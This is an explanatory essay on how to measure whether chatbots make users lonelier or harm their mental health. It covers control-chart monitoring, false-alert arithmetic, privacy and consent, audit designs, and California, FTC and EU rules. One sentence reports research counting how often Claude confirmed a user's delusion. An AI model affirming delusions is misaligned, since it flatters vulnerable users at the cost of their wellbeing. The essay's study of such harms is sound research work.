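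Researchers sometimes also cap extreme scores at 3 so that a single unusual day cannot trigger an alarm. With that cap, N's jump to 40 messages a day raises the running average to 0.3 on the first day and 0.57 on the second, when it triggers an alarm.

The value of 2.40 sets the balance between missed changes and false alarms. At this value, someone whose behaviour has not changed will trigger a false alarm after 370 observations on average, or about once a year with daily data.

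Ordinary life can also push people outside their normal range. Schreuder and colleagues cite studies in which negative mood rose by half to one standard deviation after a bad event and was about 0.4 standard deviations lower at weekends. They tested charts with separate baselines for weekends and for days with bad events. In simulations, these charts detected a coming depression up to 16 observations earlier than the standard chart. The improvement was largest when events strongly affected mood. But false alarms became more common when the simulated records of bad events contained mistakes.

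A chatbot company could easily adjust for weekends, which matter a lot for people who use a chatbot at work, but not for quarrels.

### Baselines for new users

A new user has no past to compare with. The company can begin with the average for all users and rely more on the person's own data as they accumulate. The weight on the person's own average is

weight = variance between people / (variance between people + day-to-day variance / number of days)

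Suppose people's usual numbers of daily messages have a variance of 4, and each person's days vary around their usual number with a variance of 9. After 3 days, the weight is 4 / (4 + 3) = 0.57. After 30 days, it is 4 / (4 + 0.3) = 0.93. If the average user sends 10 messages a day and a new user has averaged 14, their estimated baseline is 12.3 after 3 days and 13.7 after 30. This is the same shrinkage that multilevel models apply to people's slopes. (Neighbouring days resemble each other, so the true weights would be somewhat lower.)

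Even the best early estimate is too uncertain for a control chart. After 3 days, the baseline is typically wrong by about 1.3 messages, or 0.44 of the person's day-to-day standard deviation. If the baseline is too low by that much, the running average will drift towards 0.44 even though the person has not changed, and ordinary variation will soon push it past 0.55. After 30 days, the typical error is down to 0.18 standard deviations, so a company should wait about a month before relying on anyone's chart.

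It also has to decide whether to update the baseline. If it never does, someone whose new job requires a chatbot will set off alarms indefinitely. If it always uses the previous month, a slow decline can go unnoticed because the baseline moves with it. It could compare each person's current month with both the previous month and the same month a year earlier.

### How well control charts predict relapse

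The best test of these charts on mood is *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* (Smit and Snippe, 2023). Its participants were 41 people who had recovered from depression and were coming off antidepressants. Their phones prompted them five times a day for four months to report how restless they felt. The first 28 days served as each person's baseline.

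| | Alarm for rising restlessness | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Depression returned | 15 | 7 |
| Stayed well | 5 | 14 |

The charts detected 68% of the relapses, and three quarters of all alarms were correct. Ten of the 15 correct alarms came at least a month before the person's depression returned.

That last figure is high partly because more than half of the participants relapsed. Smit and Snippe chose a limit that would produce one false alarm every 318 days on average, so about a quarter of stable people would have one in three months. Five of the 19 people who stayed well (26%) had a false alarm. At that rate, chance would have produced alarms in five or six of the 22 people who relapsed. Alarms occurred in 15 of them, which is good evidence of a real warning sign. With so few people, however, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 86%.

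The participants were also unusually diligent, typically answering 88% of the prompts. Smit and Snippe excluded another 28 people, some because they had too little data. Among those who stayed well, 11 of 19 became significantly less restless during the study, perhaps because people tend to report stronger negative feelings when a study begins. If so, their baselines were too high, which could hide a later rise. A company that used questionnaires for its baselines could discard the first few days.

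How early a chart warns of harm depends largely on which feeling it tracks. *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes* describes a patient who answered up to ten questionnaires a day for 239 days and relapsed around day 127. His restlessness crossed the chart's limit on day 51. His ratings of feeling down crossed it briefly a couple of times, but didn't stay mostly above it until day 139, after the relapse. Schreuder and colleagues reanalysed his data and found that loneliness gave only a brief warning, and only when the chart used separate baselines for weekends and bad events. This is a single case, but it suggests that loneliness, the feeling chatbot researchers measure most often, may not be the best early warning.

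Results in bipolar disorder have been weaker. *Control charts for monitoring mood stability as a predictor of severe episodes* estimated that a simpler type of chart, applied to patients' regular mood questionnaires, detected about a third of episodes in advance, and that fewer than 10% of its alarms were correct. *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis* applied EWMA charts to phone location data, which patients supply without answering questions. Usage logs also require no questionnaires, but these studies did not test whether a change in someone's chatbot use predicts a decline in their mental health.

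### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and 0.1% of them, or 10,000 people, are deteriorating. A monitoring system detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It produces 8,000 correct alerts and 99,900 false ones, so only about 7% of alerts are correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, the system could wrongly flag no more than 0.08% of the users who aren't deteriorating.

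This system is much more accurate than any of the control charts above. With the accuracy that Smit and Snippe found, the company would get about 6,800 correct alerts and 2.6 million false ones over three months, so about 1 alert in 390 would be correct. If each stable user has a false alarm every 370 days, 10 million stable users will have about 27,000 a day.

If the 1% false-alarm rate applies to each week separately, a user who stays well has about a 40% chance of at least one false alert in a year.

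A second check would increase the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose the company sends a short questionnaire to everyone the first system flags, and it correctly identifies 80% of those who are deteriorating and wrongly flags 10% of the others. That leaves 6,400 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so 39% are now correct. But the two checks together miss 3,600 of the 10,000 people who are deteriorating, and would miss more if some of them ignored the questionnaire. There would also be more false alerts if the questionnaire tended to wrongly flag the same people as the first system.

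Monitoring people at higher risk increases the share of correct alerts even more. Suppose 100,000 users with a history of depression ask the company to watch for changes, and 5% of them are deteriorating. The original system would produce 4,000 correct alerts and 950 false ones, so 81% would be correct.

### Responding to an uncertain alert

With 8,000 correct alerts and 99,900 false ones, there are about 12 false alerts for each correct one. A response is therefore worthwhile only if it helps a person who is deteriorating at least 12 times as much as it harms someone who is not. A private message asking how the user is doing or a list of support services might meet that standard. A call to the police would not, because someone who is fine could lose their job or stop trusting the chatbot, and other users might stop mentioning how they feel.

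When an alarm goes off for a patient coming off antidepressants, the doctor can take the obvious step of pausing or returning to a higher dose. A chatbot company has no equivalent response that is known to work. The breathing and other exercises that Wierzba and colleagues studied did not measurably improve young people's mood by the next prompt. A company could test its own messages by randomly withholding some, as with break reminders, at least where the message is mild and the evidence of danger is weak.

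The mildest response is to show people their own data and let them judge. Unlike the company, they know whether a busy month was due to a breakup or a deadline. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* announced a page that lets users review up to a year of their own activity. They can also set dismissible quiet hours and break reminders.

The page would give N limited help. According to Anthropic's *See your monthly recap*, it shows a chart of daily conversations, the user's most active day and their busiest hour. N would probably notice a large rise, but only after opening the page. Claude never puts distressing topics first in a recap or counts them, though it may add sources of support. This spares people an upsetting statistic, but it also prevents them from seeing, for example, that they talked about loneliness three times in March and fifteen times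 in June. The break reminders follow limits that users choose, so they do not respond to changes from a person's usual pattern.

ChatGPT has offered a yearly recap since December 2025. In Android Authority's *Not going to lie, ChatGPT's new year end recap* (2025), a journalist described feeling a bit ashamed to be in the top 1% of users by number of messages. This ranking compares users with each other, so M would see the same result every year and N might never appear in it.

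The young people in the study by Wierzba and colleagues could also track their own moods on a dashboard. They were less distressed after the programme than before it, but they had exercises and a coach as well, so the dashboard may not have contributed to the change.

Alerting someone else is a much bigger step. In February 2026, OpenAI said that parents could receive safety notifications about their teenagers and that adults would soon be able to name a person for ChatGPT to notify. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that this option, Trusted Contact, started in May, but that someone in crisis may struggle to set it up. OpenAI could reduce this problem by asking everyone to name a contact when they open an account. A rise in messages alone would be a poor reason to notify a contact, because a large majority of the alerts would be false. A user's clear statement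 that they plan to kill themselves is much stronger evidence, and waiting for a second check could be dangerous.

### Privacy and consent

To monitor individuals, a company has to keep some information about each person's habits or mood, which many users would not want. But a control chart needs very little data. Because each day's running average depends only on the previous one and the new score, the company could store only three numbers for each user (their baseline average, its standard deviation and the current running average) and delete the daily counts. The calculation could also run on the user's phone. If the chart tracked signs of distress instead of the number of messages, a classifier could produce the daily score.

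This reduces the amount of data, but the result may still be sensitive. An employer, insurer or partner who saw a running average well above its limit could infer that someone is unwell. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that even broad summaries of someone's use can reveal sensitive patterns. It promises not to use these summaries for anything else, and it leaves out private "incognito" chats and conversations connected to health apps. Those exclusions protect users, but in a warning system they would also hide some of the most important conversations.

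The company might also misuse what it learned. A list of users who are becoming lonelier would be valuable to anyone trying to sell them a companion. It would be safest to keep the scores from advertising and growth staff and to delete them after a few months.

Consent is simplest for the panel, since people join by choice. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, but if its privacy terms allow, the company can compare the two groups' usage records and adjust for the differences it finds. Asking permission is a bigger drawback when the aim is to help individuals, because the system can't help those who don't sign up. If only 20% of users sign up, a system that detects 80% of declines will reach 1,600 of the 10,000 people who are deteriorating, assuming they are as likely to sign up as anyone else.

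Monitoring everyone by default would reach more people, including many who would have said no. Anthropic's recap is available by default to eligible users who have Claude's memory switched on, and it has no separate off switch, but Claude creates a recap only when the user opens the page. This is a reasonable compromise for a summary, but a warning that appears only when someone looks for it will miss people who do not suspect a problem. A company could instead ask each user at the start whether it may tell them about a marked change in their use and, separately, whether it may ever tell anyone else.

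Companies already change their models without asking users, and if everyone will get the new model within weeks, randomising the release only decides who gets it first. Some people will still object that this experiments on users without their knowledge, and they are right if the company has reason to think the new model could harm people. The company would then need users' explicit consent, and it should stop the release if the early group starts to do worse.

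## Outside audits and legal reporting

When a company studies its own users, it decides what to measure and what to publish. To test a claim that its chatbot does not make people lonelier, an outsider would need records of how much the same people used the chatbot over time, repeated measurements of their loneliness, and some variation in use that was not caused by events in their lives. The outsider would also need to hear from people who quit. Audits vary in how much of this evidence they provide.

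### Scripted and simulated users

In the simplest audit, researchers pose as users, send the chatbot messages written in advance and score the replies. They can also have a second language model play the user, which makes long conversations easier to test. For example, they can have the same invented teenager describe the same quarrel to two versions of a chatbot a hundred times each. A clear difference in the replies must then come from the versions.

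A few tests can reveal a fault. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, more than a dozen new accounts produced no alert to a parent. If each account independently had a 50% chance of producing an alert, twelve failures in a row would happen about once in 4,000 tries. The testers could conclude that alerts were unreliable on newly linked accounts, but not that any teenager was worse off as a result.

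Auditors cannot measure wellbeing with test accounts, because the accounts do not belong to real users. A simulated user can produce the sentence "I feel lonelier than last week", but a language model wrote it and it does not describe anyone's feelings. To estimate harm from a chatbot's replies, an auditor would also have to know how many real users receive such replies and how the replies affect them. For example, scoring the replies in the trial by Kirk and colleagues would not have shown that friendlier chatbots increased attachment without detectably changing emotional health.

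### Donated conversations and repeated surveys

Masiello (2025), in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation*, argues that scripted prompts show only what researchers imagine young people do with chatbots. Masiello, whose firm advises chatbot companies, recommends studying the real conversations of people who have agreed to take part. Many chatbots let users export their history, so researchers can collect it without the company's help. An audit of this kind could work as follows:

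1. Recruit users and ask them every two weeks how lonely they are and what has happened in their lives.
2. After six months, ask them to donate their histories from every chatbot they use.
3. Use software to turn the histories into hours of use and types of conversation, then delete the text.
4. Compare each person's loneliness in periods of heavier and lighter use.

Unlike a company's records, donated histories can cover a person's use both before and after they switch chatbots. They may also start before the first survey and show how a habit grew.

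Zhang and colleagues used both methods to study Character.AI. The donated histories showed far more companionship than users' stated reasons for using the app suggested. But with only two surveys, the researchers could not tell whether people became lonelier after using the app more than usual.

People may also refuse to share the conversations that matter most, or delete them before sharing the rest. An auditor can also survey the people who refuse, to see whether they are lonelier than those who share.

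Researchers can learn more from surveys and donated records when they also change how much people use a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues blocked AI assistants, which let them estimate the average effect of two weeks without access to OpenAI's systems.

### Access to company data

A company's records cover all its users, including people who would never join a study. Sharma and colleagues, who included outside researchers, could estimate from Claude conversations how often Claude did things such as confirm a delusion. But they looked only at single conversations, so they could not show whether any user had changed. To find out, an auditor needs to link each account's conversations to one another and to the user's answers about wellbeing.

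The auditor also has to trust that the company has handed over everything, though its records can be checked against donated histories. If 200 volunteers each donate 50 conversations and the company has left 5% of conversations out of its records, about 500 of the 10,000 donated conversations would be missing from those records.

### California's two laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers companion chatbots, defined as those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. From 1 July 2027, companies must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports.

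SB 243 requires a yearly count of referrals, not a measure of change in the same users. A count of 10,000 referrals could mean that 10,000 people each received one or that 500 people each received twenty. A company could also report a low number because its chatbot failed to recognise people in danger. The reports may contain only the items listed in the law, which do not include the number of users, so readers can't tell from them whether a company with 50,000 referrals has a higher rate than one with 20,000.

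According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up and to undergo regular outside audits. The signed law does not include either requirement.

California did adopt audits in a second law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", which the governor signed in September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies whose companion chatbots are open to children must have a child safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if that is later, and then every two years. The auditor reports whether the company has the required policies and follows them, and describes how the company tested its safety measures.

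SB 1119 does not require anyone to count troubled users or measure change in the same users. A company could satisfy the auditor with good procedures and thorough scripted tests, even if no one had measured how children's wellbeing had changed. The law also covers psychological harm only if it is "severe", so a small rise in loneliness among many children might not count.

The version of the bill described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) would have given qualified researchers anonymised, aggregated audit data, but the signed law does not. Such data would have shown change in the same children only if the auditors had measured it.

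The new law could still give researchers a natural experiment. From July 2027, children's accounts will by default be limited to one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change these limits. Researchers could compare the change in loneliness among heavy teenage users in California with the change among those in states without such a rule. The defaults also turn off notifications and restrict the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, so the comparison would estimate the combined effect of these changes. Researchers would have to start measuring loneliness before July 2027.

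### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they check their chatbots for harm, especially to children and teenagers. The companies included OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. The FTC used its power to carry out studies without a specific law enforcement purpose.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) required monthly figures for each age group, such as the median and 95th percentile of users' daily minutes on the product. The figures are repeated each month, but they do not track the same people. Suppose five users spend 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes a day with a chatbot. The next month the heaviest user leaves, the other four each add 10 minutes, and a new user starts at 10. The daily totals are again 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes, so every percentile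 is unchanged, even though everyone who stayed is using the chatbot more.

Another part of the order could produce better evidence. It required companies to describe any research they had on possible links between their products and negative effects, including A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different users. The FTC should learn of any existing company research that followed the same users over time, but the order did not require companies to start such research.

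FTC Commissioner Melissa Holyoak called for a study of how companion chatbots might affect young people's relationships, mental health and wellbeing. The FTC did not appear to have published its findings by late 2026. When it does, it will report companies' confidential information only in aggregated or anonymous form, so outsiders may be unable to check the underlying studies.

### Researcher access in the European Union

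The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data to study risks to society, but only from very large online platforms and search engines, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives the threshold for these categories as 45 million monthly users in the EU.

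On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that this was a first for an AI chatbot. The new duties apply from January 2027. They do not cover companion apps such as Replika unless the Commission designates those too.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. The answer matters for research on loneliness because people confide in the chat function.

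If researchers can obtain chat data, EU rules would allow a good audit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists individual users' engagement histories and A/B test results among the data that researchers can request. It is also meant to let them combine company data with data from other sources. For such an audit, a team could recruit ChatGPT users, survey them every two weeks and, with their consent, link their answers to OpenAI's records.

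The EU rules do not require companies to measure change in the same users over time, but unlike the American rules, they could allow outside researchers to measure it. The researchers would have to survey users themselves if the company had not collected loneliness scores.

Access has been slow so far. In the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), a team describes requesting data from TikTok the day the application portal opened in October 2025. Nearly four months later, the team learned that its application had failed on five of seven points. In May 2026 regulators were still meeting companies to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine report that by September the group AlgorithmWatch was using its access to study whether Google's AI summaries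 reduce visits to news sites.

### What an audit report should contain

An audit of harm to users should include the following:

- The estimand. Nobody can test whether a chatbot is "safe for users". An auditor can test whether adults who receive a new version are lonelier after six months, on average, than adults who keep the old one.
- Repeated measurements of the same people. If loneliness differs between surveys of two separate groups, the groups may simply contain different kinds of people.
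- Separate within-person and between-person results. A pooled slope close to zero can hide a harmful slope within every user.
- The spread of individual effects across the whole population, with its margin of error. An average near zero can hide a harmed minority.
- Follow-up of people who left. They may be lonelier than those who stayed.
- The time scale. The report should give the gap between measurements, the length of the study and how slow a harm it could have detected, so that readers do not take a short study as evidence against slow harm.
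- An analysis plan with a date, and a list of any departures from it. With three measures of use, four of wellbeing and two time periods, an analyst can run 24 tests. If there were no real effects, about one would still be significant at the 5% threshold. If there were real harms, a company could publish only the tests that missed them.

### Applying the list to Anthropic's study

Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude users does well on several of these items. It linked usage records to survey answers, surveyed some people twice and reported both within-person and between-person results. But two surveys are too few for an auditor to tell whether some people's use rose before or after their confidence did.

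A bigger problem is that, without a comparison group, the study can estimate how ratings changed among people who answered twice, but not how Claude affected them.

The spread of individual changes would also be hard to estimate from these data. The questions' internal consistency was about 0.65, so perhaps 35% of the variance in each survey was random error. Subtracting one survey from the other would then produce changes with a standard deviation of

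√(2 × 0.35) = 0.84

times that of the original scores, even if nobody's true rating had moved. Some people would seem to have lost a lot of confidence and others to have gained a lot. A third survey a few days after the second would help, because true ratings would hardly have changed in between, and most of the difference would be error.

More than 70% of the people in the first survey did not answer the second. Anthropic could check its records to see how many of them had stopped using Claude, but it would have to contact them to find out how they felt. Six months is long enough to detect some changes that a four-week trial would miss, though not harm that long-term users had suffered before March. An auditor would ask for a dated plan showing which usage measures and ratings Anthropic had intended to compare.

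An auditor could use these data to confirm that average ratings changed little among the paying users who answered twice, but the data would not support a claim that Claude is harmless.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Companies object that audits are expensive. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called SB 1119's requirements burdensome, and another group said they would cost startups disproportionately. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns that differing rules would make compliance harder.

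The measurements need not cost much. If 2,000 people answer a short questionnaire every two weeks for a year and receive $2 each time, the payments come to $104,000. That is about 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, though staff and analysis would cost extra. If the company randomly gave half of these people a new version, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations between the two groups.

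Even this could burden a startup. SB 1119 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032, but that probably leaves many companion apps unaudited, and their users may be the most attached. It would be better for small companies to share one panel, with the same questions for users of every app. SB 1119 already reduces duplication by accepting an audit done for another law if its scope is substantially similar.

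Privacy is a stronger objection, because people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Masiello argues that chatbot histories are easier to share than social media data because they involve only one user. This is only partly true, since people also write about their partners, friends and colleagues. But most items on the list do not require an auditor to read conversations. Hours of use, classifier labels and survey answers would be enough, and the auditor could analyse them on a secure system without taking copies. SB 243 bans personal information from companies' reports, but a company could still follow the same users internally and publish only the average change, which identifies nobody.

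Companies also fear revealing trade secrets, but an auditor who wants to know whether users became lonelier does not need the model's code or training data. Both California and the EU allow extra security where information is sensitive. Under SB 1119, a company can restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on its premises. Under the EU regulation, commercial interests can change how researchers get access but are not automatic grounds for refusing it.

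California's limits on access to audit results are harder to justify. The attorney general receives a summary of each audit but can obtain the full report only for cause, and the public sees only a high-level summary. The state could keep technical details confidential and still require companies to publish any measured effect on users, its margin of error and the number of people who dropped out.
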